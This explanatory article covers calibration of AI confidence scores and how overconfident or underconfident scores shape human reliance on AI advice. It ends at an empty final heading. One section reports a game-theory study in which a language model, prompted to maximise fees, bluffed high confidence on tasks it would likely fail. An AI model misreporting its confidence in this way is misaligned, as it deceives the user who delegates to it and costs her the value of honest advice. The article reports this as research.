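# Effects of overconfident and underconfident AI confidence scores on human reliance

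## What a confidence score claims and how it can be wrong

AI systems that help people make decisions often give each answer a confidence score, which is the stated probability that the answer is correct. For example, a bank's software may predict with 90% confidence that a borrower will repay a loan, and the loan officer must decide whether to accept or overrule the prediction. Similar scores accompany medical diagnoses, fraud alerts and weather forecasts, and they are often too high or too low. Experiments on how people use AI advice multiplied from about 2020, and some of them measure how inaccurate scores affect the people who read them.

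A confidence score matters because it applies to a single prediction. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that a system's overall accuracy doesn't help people judge a single prediction, and that people usually can't tell directly whether a recommendation is right. The score can also change a decision even when the prediction stays the same. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding. A forecast of "no rain" with 70% confidence means a 30% chance of rain, which would lead many couples to move indoors.

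How much a given score means depends on the number of options. In an early experiment (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*), the AI chose between two answers, so its scores ran from 50% to 100%, and a score of 55% was close to a coin toss. With three options, 55% is well above the 33% expected from random guessing.

### Calibration

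A confidence score is a probability, so nobody can check it against one answer. It takes a batch. Calibration is the agreement between scores and results: of the answers at 80%, 80% are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the AI's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the score. They add that no real system gets there.

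Overconfidence means that the scores are higher than the share of correct answers. If a forecaster's software gives rain a 90% chance on a hundred days and it rains on 70 of them, the software is overconfident. Underconfidence is the reverse, say a 70% score on answers that are right 90% of the time. Miscalibration covers both, whether it runs along the whole scale or only part of it. (Neural networks, the software behind most current AI, lean towards overconfidence for reasons that have to do with how people build and train them.)

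Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence score of 90% and 40 with a score of 60%. It gets 45 of the first group right (75%) and 24 of the second (60%). Its average score is 78% and its accuracy is 69%, so it is overconfident by nine percentage points overall. All of the excess comes from the 90% answers, so a user can take this AI's 60% scores at face value.

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups ("bins") with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bigger bins more weight:

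$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

n is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m; acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their average score. For the 100 answers above, the formula gives 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

An ECE of 0.09 is realistic. Nizri and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict rain in Australia, and its ECE was 0.089. They then recalibrated it, meaning they adjusted its scores to match its accuracy, and the ECE fell to 0.008. Accuracy hardly changed (79.5% before, 79.7% after).

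A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, with one point for each bin. A calibrated AI's points lie on the diagonal. Overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins rise above it, so the 60/40 example has one point on the line and one below it at (0.90, 0.75). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that ECE measures only the distance between score and accuracy, while the diagram also shows the direction. An ECE of 0.09 could equally come from an underconfident AI. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, as Guo and colleagues mention, so a large dip may come from only three answers.

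### Why matching averages are not enough

Comparing an AI's average score with its overall accuracy can hide errors that binning reveals. Suppose an AI gives half its answers a score of 90% and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half a score of 50% and gets 60% of them right. Its average score and its accuracy are both 70%, because its overconfidence at the top of the scale cancels its underconfidence at the bottom. But every score is ten points off, so its ECE is 0.10, slightly worse than that of the AI with the nine-point excess.

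In *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk prediction, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) rank four levels of calibration by strictness. The weakest requires only that the averages agree. The second also rules out scores that are too extreme, which was the problem in the half-and-half example. The third matches the definition used here, that 80% of the answers scored at 80% are correct. The fourth requires the right probability for every possible combination of inputs, a standard they call utopian.

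Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, built three versions of an AI that was right on 70% of tasks. The scores averaged 60% in the underconfident version, 70% in the well-calibrated one and 80% in the overconfident one, and individual scores varied by up to 15 points around those averages. "Well-calibrated" in that study therefore means that the average score matched the AI's accuracy, so an answer scored at 80% need not be right more often than one scored at 60%.

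ECE is a better check than the averages, but *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) warns that it depends heavily on how the bins are drawn. For example, putting all of the half-and-half AI's answers into a single bin lowers its ECE from 0.10 to zero. Small samples also distort ECE. A perfectly calibrated AI that gives 40 answers at 60% confidence will get 24 right on average, but it could easily get 21 or 27. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these chance differences add up across bins instead of canceling out. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, prefers the name "estimated calibration error" because the figure always comes from a finite sample. For a precise calibration curve in medicine, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event in question and 200 who did not.

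A calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. If the errors are independent, someone who reads ten such answers has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). So one confident mistake is very weak evidence that the scores are too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration concerns the level of the scores, while discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, whatever that level is. Li and Steyvers call discrimination metacognitive sensitivity, a term from psychology, and forecasters also call it resolution. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

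Confidence scores can be well calibrated, or good at separating right answers from wrong ones, without being both. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of an AI that scores every correct answer 100% and every wrong one 99%. A user who knew this pattern could reject exactly the wrong answers, but the scores are badly calibrated because the answers scored 99% are never right. An AI that is right 70% of the time and scores every answer 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

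| 100 answers from an imaginary AI | Average score | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 at 90% (45 right), 40 at 60% (24 right) | 78% | 69% | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 50 at 90% (40 right), 50 at 50% (30 right) | 70% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 100 at 70% (70 right) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 70 at 100% (all right), 30 at 99% (all wrong) | 99.7% | 70% | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Real systems can also rank people about equally well while differing in how accurate their predicted risks are. Van Calster and colleagues compare two formulas for a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which a validation study had checked on two million people in the United Kingdom. The AUC, which here measures how well a formula ranks patients who fell ill above those who didn't, was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. If treatment started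 at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers note that adjusting the scores afterwards can often fix calibration, while improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. In the 60/40 example, relabelling every 90% as 75% brings the ECE to zero but leaves the AUC at 0.58 because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

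### Reliance

Reliance means acting on the AI's advice, which is different from saying that one trusts the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. The two don't always match, because people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

Over-reliance is following the AI's advice when it is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. The terms for these errors vary a lot. Li and colleagues call them "misuse" and "disuse", respectively, while *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study with logic puzzles, uses "automation bias" and "conservatism bias". Automation bias often has a wider meaning. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also covers people overlooking a problem because an automated system failed to flag it, when there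 is no advice to follow.

Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct after the person has seen the AI's advice. It is the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed (16 of 22), but on its own it can hide how often people follow bad advice. If an AI is right on 90 questions out of 100, a person who copies every answer reaches a team accuracy of 90% while following all 10 wrong answers.

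### The usual experiment

In most of these experiments, including 20 of the 22 studies in the review, the person answers, sees the AI's answer and score, then answers again. This format comes from older research on advice between humans, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and makes the final decision.

Zhang and colleagues had 72 people recruited online guess whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants answered 20 practice questions, then 40 that counted. For each question, they first made their own prediction. Depending on their group, they then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence score, both or neither, and chose whether to keep their own prediction or take the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final choice and lost two for each wrong one. The score was a sentence giving the number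 of times out of 10 that the model was correct on similar individuals. Li and colleagues used photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and showed the score as a percentage with a pointer on a coloured bar.

The first answer is a baseline. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that it lets researchers compare the final decisions with what the person alone, the AI alone, or the best possible combination of the two would have achieved. In the census task, participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%.

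When a person and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or would have given that answer anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about its own measure, which counts only cases where one of the two starts out right and the other wrong. A person who was right and switches to the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, and a person who was wrong and rejects the AI's right answer has under-relied. In the other two cases, the person keeps a right answer or gives up a wrong one, as a good user would.

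Many studies count differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. About half of the studies in the review use an older scheme that also counts people as over-relying when they started with a wrong answer, saw the AI give the same one, and kept it. Li and colleagues define their disuse rate as the percentage of tasks in which the participant did not switch to the AI's correct answer. As worded, that includes tasks where the participant already had the correct answer, so their disuse rates will look far higher than an under-reliance rate that covers only disagreements.

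A few experiments don't ask participants for an initial answer before showing them the prediction. In the rain study by Nizri and colleagues, participants saw the forecast straight away and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, from 1 to 5. This may be closer to how people encounter weather forecasts, but it doesn't show what participants would have done without the forecast. In the same paper's loan study, participants rated the application first and could revise their rating after seeing the prediction.

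Experiments often use a scripted AI. Li and colleagues wrote all of the AI's answers and scores in advance, and seven of the 22 reviewed studies simulated the AI in some way. Scripting makes an experiment less realistic, but it lets experimenters raise or lower the scores without changing the AI's accuracy. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were laypeople or online crowd workers.

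## Why AI systems show too much or too little confidence

When researchers script an AI, they choose its confidence scores. In a working system, the score usually comes out of the same calculation as the answer. A classifier is a model that picks one of a fixed set of options, such as "will repay" or "won't repay". It computes a raw number for each option, the logit, which can be any size. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

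$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of option k and p_k is its probability. The classifier picks the option with the highest probability and shows that probability as its confidence score.

When a model chooses between two options, its confidence score depends only on the gap between their logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give a score of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, and so do logits of 12 and 10. A gap of 4 gives 98%. The formula doesn't include how often past answers were right, so whether answers with a gap of 2 are right 88% of the time depends on how large training has made the logits.

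### Why training raises the scores

Training adjusts a model to lower its "loss", a penalty computed on examples with known answers. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is 0.13 if that probability is 88% and 0.02 if it is 98%. So the model can lower its loss on an example it already gets right by giving the right answer an even higher probability.

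Guo and colleagues trace overconfidence to an incentive in training. Once a large network gets almost every training example right, it can reduce the training loss further mainly by raising its confidence. This does no harm on the training examples, because the network is right nearly all the time. On new examples it makes more mistakes, but its confidence scores don't fall to match.

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports this pattern in a 110-layer ResNet, a type of image-recognition network, trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images got worse. The network was picking the right category more often, but its estimates of how likely its answers were to be right had become less accurate.

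"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo and colleagues, 2017) made overconfidence a standard worry about neural networks. A five-layer network from the 1990s had an average confidence score close to its accuracy on a set of photographs. A ResNet, a newer and deeper network, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on the same photographs. ECE is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Most of the networks tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, when they used batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and when they used less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim that these choices cause the overconfidence.

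### Temperature scaling

The same paper popularised a very simple repair. Temperature scaling works as follows:

1. Set aside some examples with known answers that the model hasn't trained on.
2. Divide every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax.
3. Search for the T that gives the lowest loss on those examples.
4. Keep that T and use it for every new answer.

For the two-option answer with a logit gap of 2 and a score of 88%, a temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1 and lowers the score to e/(e + 1), or 73%. Temperatures below 1 widen the gap, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles it to 4 and raises the score to 98%. The same option keeps the highest logit, so the AI's answers and accuracy don't change. With two options, the order of the scores across answers doesn't change either, so discrimination stays the same.

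For the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues also tried a version with a separate multiplier for each category, but the multipliers came out nearly equal, which suggests that the network's scores were wrong in much the same way for every category.

Temperature scaling uses a single temperature that either lowers all of an AI's confidence scores or raises all of them, so it can't correct the scores of an AI that is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. It also depends on the examples used to set the temperature being similar to the cases the AI will meet later.

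### Newer networks and unfamiliar data

The link between bigger networks and overconfidence weakened in later models. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that several of the newest were both accurate and well calibrated. The best of these didn't use convolution, the sliding-filter design behind ResNets. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. The amount of training data explained little of the difference in calibration, and one family's ECE barely changed when its initial training set grew 300-fold.

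*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs, whereas work four years earlier had found overconfidence. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing its answers, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

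Hekler and colleagues then applied 19 kinds of damage to the photographs, each at five levels of severity. Damage generally lowers accuracy more than confidence. The older models, already overconfident, became much more so. The newer models started out underconfident, so their accuracy fell closer to their confidence and their ECE improved.

Fitting a temperature on clean photographs corrects the underconfidence there, but the corrected scores are too high when photographs are badly damaged. At the two highest levels of damage, temperature scaling left EVA with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than no correction at all (by 0.018 and 0.034). A system can therefore pass a calibration test before release and still show inflated scores on blurry or unusual inputs, where it also makes the most mistakes.

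The ImageNet results also don't fully hold for medical images. On four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than the transformers, whether old or new. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's age or type whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, and has to measure this on the kind of data the system will be used on.

### Where underconfidence comes from

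Some underconfidence comes from training methods designed to keep a model from fitting its examples too closely, a problem called overfitting. Hekler and colleagues describe the newer image models as trained with heavy pretraining and advanced methods of this kind. Label smoothing, a common one, sets the target for the right answer at, say, 90% instead of 100%. A model that hit those targets exactly would show about 90% confidence even on images it never gets wrong. Guo and colleagues had already found that a stronger weight-decay penalty kept improving calibration after it stopped improving accuracy, so the best setting for accuracy can differ from the best setting for confidence scores.

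Over-correction can also make an AI underconfident. Suppose an AI's answers with a logit gap of 2 are right 73% of the time in everyday use, so the correct temperature is 2. If the developer fits the temperature on unusually hard cases, the result might be 4. Dividing the gap by 4 shrinks it to 0.5 and lowers the score to 62%, which is 11 points too low. The correction has made an overconfident AI underconfident without changing its answers.

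### Language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and treat the highest as the confidence score.

Token probabilities work less well as a measure of confidence outside multiple choice, where a sentence can have a low probability simply because there were many ways to word it. They also fail when the model writes out its reasoning first. For *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) planned to test token probabilities against correct answers. They changed the plan because a model that has already written "the answer should be C" will give C a very high probability at the next step, however doubtful the reasoning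 was. Many commercial models also don't provide token probabilities.

The alternative is to prompt the model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers call this number stated (or verbalised) confidence. The model generates it as text, so it can reflect how people usually express confidence in addition to anything the model computes about the question.

It isn't settled whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better calibrated. Michael and colleagues, who compared them only on GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, found stated confidence slightly better calibrated and token probabilities usually higher. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found token probabilities much better calibrated. For one model, Qwen3 30B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 from token probabilities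 and 0.68 from stated percentages. But they asked for a separate percentage on each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that gives every option a high number will score badly on that test, even if its number for its preferred answer is reasonable.

Much of the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy seems to come from training after the initial learning stage. Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of six openly available models on the same exam questions. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average ECE also rose, from 0.06 to 0.22. Most of the increase in ECE came from the extra training, and a smaller part came from the chat format in which people normally use the models.

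Their experiment doesn't separate human ratings from the other parts of that training, but ratings are the usual explanation. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict what people will like, then train the language model to score well on it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. Michael and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism.

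A model's confidence can also depend on whether an answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the same answer both as its own reply and as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Putting the model's answer in the user's message lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) without retraining.

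Models' stated confidence also clusters at a few high, round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, put about 3,100 questions to each of six models. For every model, the three most common scores covered at least 78% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95, and 85% of the answers with that score were right.

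Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy was 78%, so on these figures a score of 100 gave almost no information about whether a particular answer was correct. Dai and Wang also report an AUC of 0.79 for the same model, which is hard to reconcile with that. For every model they tried, a scale from 0 to 20 distinguished correct from incorrect answers somewhat better than the usual 0 to 100.

### How well calibrated are current models?

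Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended strongly on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had already found in people and named the hard-easy effect.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The model then gave the probability that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real odds from official US life tables. The models stated an average of 34% for the one-year margin, where the real figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where the real figure was 92%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but much less than accuracy did.

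Whether a model is overconfident can depend on how hard the questions are. Benchmarks tend to be hard, since easy ones don't separate the best models, so they tend to show overconfidence. The same model may be underconfident on the simpler questions that many users ask it. In the study, all but one small model were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test.

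ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found underconfidence in one of the strongest models they tested. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models. Some questions were unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. On the unknowable ones, the better models mostly stated 25%, the odds of a blind guess among four options, yet they were right more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

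The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

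A poor Brier score can mean that a model's confidence is miscalibrated, or that it doesn't separate good answers from bad ones. The perfectly calibrated AI that gives every answer 70% confidence, for example, has a Brier score of 0.21, which is also worse than blind guessing.

Studies that report expected calibration error (ECE) differ a lot on which models are well calibrated. The table adds *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (*Stress-Testing*, 2026), which tests models on logical proofs.

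| Study | Task | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and Wang | General knowledge, school maths, common misconceptions | GPT-5.2: 0.08 | Qwen3-30B: 0.17 |
| Michael and colleagues | Guessing age at death | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.025 | Claude Haiku 3: 0.267 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Exam questions, token probabilities | Llama 3.1 70B: 0.11 | Gemma 3 4B: 0.42 |
| *Stress-Testing* | Proofs | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1: 0.12 | Several models above 0.4, including Gemini 2.5 Pro |

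Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best figure on one task and a bad one on another. The studies also use different methods to get confidence scores and to bin them, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Dai and Wang's study and *Stress-Testing* include Gemini 3.1, from early 2026, while the newest models in the other two studies date from 2025.

### When a high score pays

A confidence score can be wrong because the system estimated it badly, but also because the system earns more when the score is high. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models the second case with game theory. A user has a series of tasks, and she can hand each one to an AI agent for a fee or do it herself, which takes effort but always works.

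In the test version, a finished task is worth 1, her own effort costs 0.50, and the agent charges a fee of 0.10 whether it succeeds or fails. Doing the task herself leaves her with 0.50. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating leaves her with p − 0.10 on average, so she should delegate when p is above 60%.

Each task is either easy for the agent (an 85% chance of success) or hard (15%). The agent knows which, and reports "high" or "low" confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or weak (20%). She updates her beliefs as she goes, but she sees how the agent performs only on tasks she delegates.

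Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, because a strategic agent would gain by changing its own behaviour. Suppose that strategic agents told the truth too, and that the user expected them to. She would take a high report to mean an easy task and put any failure down to the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, so she would learn nothing about the agent's honesty from a failure. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

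How much a strategic agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it always reports high confidence. If one failure would cost it the next fee, it bluffs only some of the time, unless it values the current fee at more than about 85% of the next one, where 85% is the chance that a bluff ends in failure. Within this middle range of trust, more trust can lead to more bluffing. A strategic agent reports low confidence on an easy task only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, because honest agents report high confidence on every easy task, she won't take a low report as a better sign than a high one, and the agent gains nothing by underreporting.

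The researchers then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. The prompt gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't be an honest mistake. Over about 4,000 trials, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. Where the theory predicts that an agent should always bluff, the model did so 72% of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

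The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent, that it should maximise its fees, and that its report need not match the truth. The result therefore shows that a model will misreport its confidence when its instructions reward and permit this, but not how often a commercial assistant does so unprompted. Four other versions of the prompt produced bluffing rates between 62% and 86%, so the wording also mattered a good deal.

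Another test used real multiple-choice maths questions, without giving the model its odds. The model answered each question once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game.

| 1,088 pairs of answers | Plain request | Inside the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between the two | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
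| Accuracy of answers scored 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but almost two thirds of the increase came from lower accuracy, which Arghal and colleagues couldn't explain. They tried shortening the prompt, removing the length limit and dropping the instruction to reason, and the model still did worse inside the game. The incentive more easily explains why the scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Inside the game, 56% of the reported scores were exactly 100%, so they were little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

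Finally, they calculated how much the bluffing hurts a user, relative to the gain she would get from having an honest agent instead of none. A user who takes every report at face value loses 68% of that gain, and she couldn't recover 71% of the loss even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffs. With an able strategic agent that bluffs at the measured rate, a high report is right about 76% of the time instead of 85%, so delegating still makes sense. With a weak one, a high report is right about 36% of the time, and she would do better to ignore the agent.

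These percentages come from a calculation that assumes a user who updates her beliefs perfectly, and no people took part. They average over a grid of situations in which the share of honest agents runs from 10% to 90%, and they assume that the user's beliefs about those shares are correct. The calculation also gives weak agents the bluffing rate measured for able ones, although a smaller test found that the model bluffed 11 points less often when the prompt described it as weak. The experiment didn't measure agents' reports in the second round, where about two thirds of the user's loss occurs, and the calculation assumes that every strategic agent reports high there. However, the 68% comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and the loss reached 85% with the worst prompt.

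## How a wrong score turns into a wrong decision

A miscalibrated score changes the outcome only if it changes what the user does with the AI's answer. In a simple model of that choice, the user takes the AI's answer if the displayed score is higher than their own chance of being right, and otherwise keeps their own answer.

Call the user's own chance h, the displayed score s, and the true share of correct answers at that score q. Suppose the score is too high, so s is above q. If h is below q, the user follows the AI, which is the better choice anyway. If h is above s, the user ignores the AI, and that is also the better choice. The trouble comes when h lies between q and s. The user then takes an answer that is right with probability q and gives up one that was right with probability h, so they lose h − q. When the score is too low, the user can end up keeping their own answer although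 the AI's was better, and they lose q − h. In one formula:

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} |h - q| & \text{if } h \text{ lies between } q \text{ and } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The displayed score determines whether a user loses accuracy by following the AI, but not how much. If the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 60%, following the AI lowers the user's accuracy by ten percentage points, whether the displayed score is 75% or 99%.

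The model assumes that users know their own chance of being right, that they take scores at face value, that their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and that all mistakes are equally serious. These assumptions don't hold for real people, but the basic mechanism does appear in their behaviour. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants who saw confidence scores were more likely to accept a wrong answer from the AI when its score was too high than when its score was about right.

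### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of cases in one half and 60% in the other, while the user alone is right on 70% in both. With calibrated scores, the user follows the AI on the 80% cases and keeps their own answers on the 60% cases. Out of 100 cases, they get 40 right in the first half and 35 in the second, so team accuracy is 75%, five points above the 70% that either gets alone.

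If every score is raised by 15 points, the screen shows 95% and 75%. Both are above 70%, so the user always follows the AI and gets its overall accuracy, 70%. If every score is lowered by 15 points, the screen shows 65% and 45%, so the user never follows the AI and is again right 70% of the time. Raising the scores by only 5 points gives 85% and 65%, which are still on either side of 70%, so the user makes the same decisions as with the original scores.

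The user's choice matters only when their answer differs from the AI's, which happens 42 times in 100 if the task has two options.

| Out of 100 cases | AI right, user wrong | User right, AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 50 where the AI is right 80% of the time | 12 | 7 |
| The 50 where the AI is right 60% of the time | 9 | 14 |

Following the AI on the first half therefore fixes 12 mistakes and adds 7, and overruling it on the second half avoids 14 mistakes and adds 9. So a user who makes the best possible use of perfectly calibrated scores still follows wrong advice 7 times and rejects right advice 9 times. An experimenter who counts these as over-reliance and under-reliance would record 16 errors that the user could not have avoided.

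*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person takes the AI's answer, and compares it with the share in which a rational user would. Here the rational share is 19 out of 42, or 45%. Inflated scores push the person's reliance to 100%, and deflated scores push it to 0%. Either way, the person loses all five points that combining their judgment with the AI's could add.

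Following the AI the right share of the time isn't enough, though, because a user who followed it in a random 45% of disagreements would also end up at 70%. The framework therefore distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. It measures both as lost payoff, because following the wrong source matters little when the user and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

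### Weaker and stronger users

With the same AI, the calculation gives very different results for a user who is right 50% of the time and for one who is right 90% of the time.

| User alone | Calibrated scores | 5 points too high | 15 points too high | 15 points too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 90% |

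The weaker user should always follow this AI. Overconfident scores encourage that, but underconfident scores make the 60% cases look like 45%, so the user keeps their own less accurate answers in those cases. The stronger user should never follow this AI, but overconfident scores make the 80% cases look like 95%, which tempts the user to replace their own answers with the AI's less accurate ones.

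The harm from each error is also limited. If every score is too low, any answer the user accepts is more likely to be right than its score indicates, so the user may miss useful help but never does worse than they would alone. If every score is too high, any answer the user rejects is less likely to be right than its score indicates, so the team never does worse than the AI alone. An overconfident AI can still make a skilled person less accurate than they would be unaided, as in the bottom row.

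The same reasoning explains why a team's gain depends on how close its members are in skill. In the example, users gain from combining their judgment with the AI's only if their own accuracy is between 60% and 80%. The gain over the better of the two is largest at 70%, where user and AI are equally accurate, and falls to 2.5 points for a user at 65% or 75%. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite earlier work whose data showed that a human and an AI together can outperform either one alone only when their accuracies are close enough. How close they must be depends on the correlation between their confidence scores. Pairs of people judging images showed a similar pattern.

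Overall accuracy can also hide cases where the person is better than the AI, or the reverse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking language model output with 1,918 examples, the researchers assigned people the cases where the AI's confidence was low, and the people were more accurate than the AI on them. Assigning cases this way works only if low scores mark the cases where the AI is less accurate.

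As the AI gets stronger, there are likely to be fewer cases where the person can correct it, and the person may also stop correcting it in the cases that remain. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that a team beats both its members only if each can catch and correct enough of the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they found a "dominance trap", in which people became less willing to intervene when the AI had a strong advantage. Under the threshold model, inflated scores do little harm to users who are far weaker than their AI, while deflated scores can do more.

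### Why a large calibration error can be harmless

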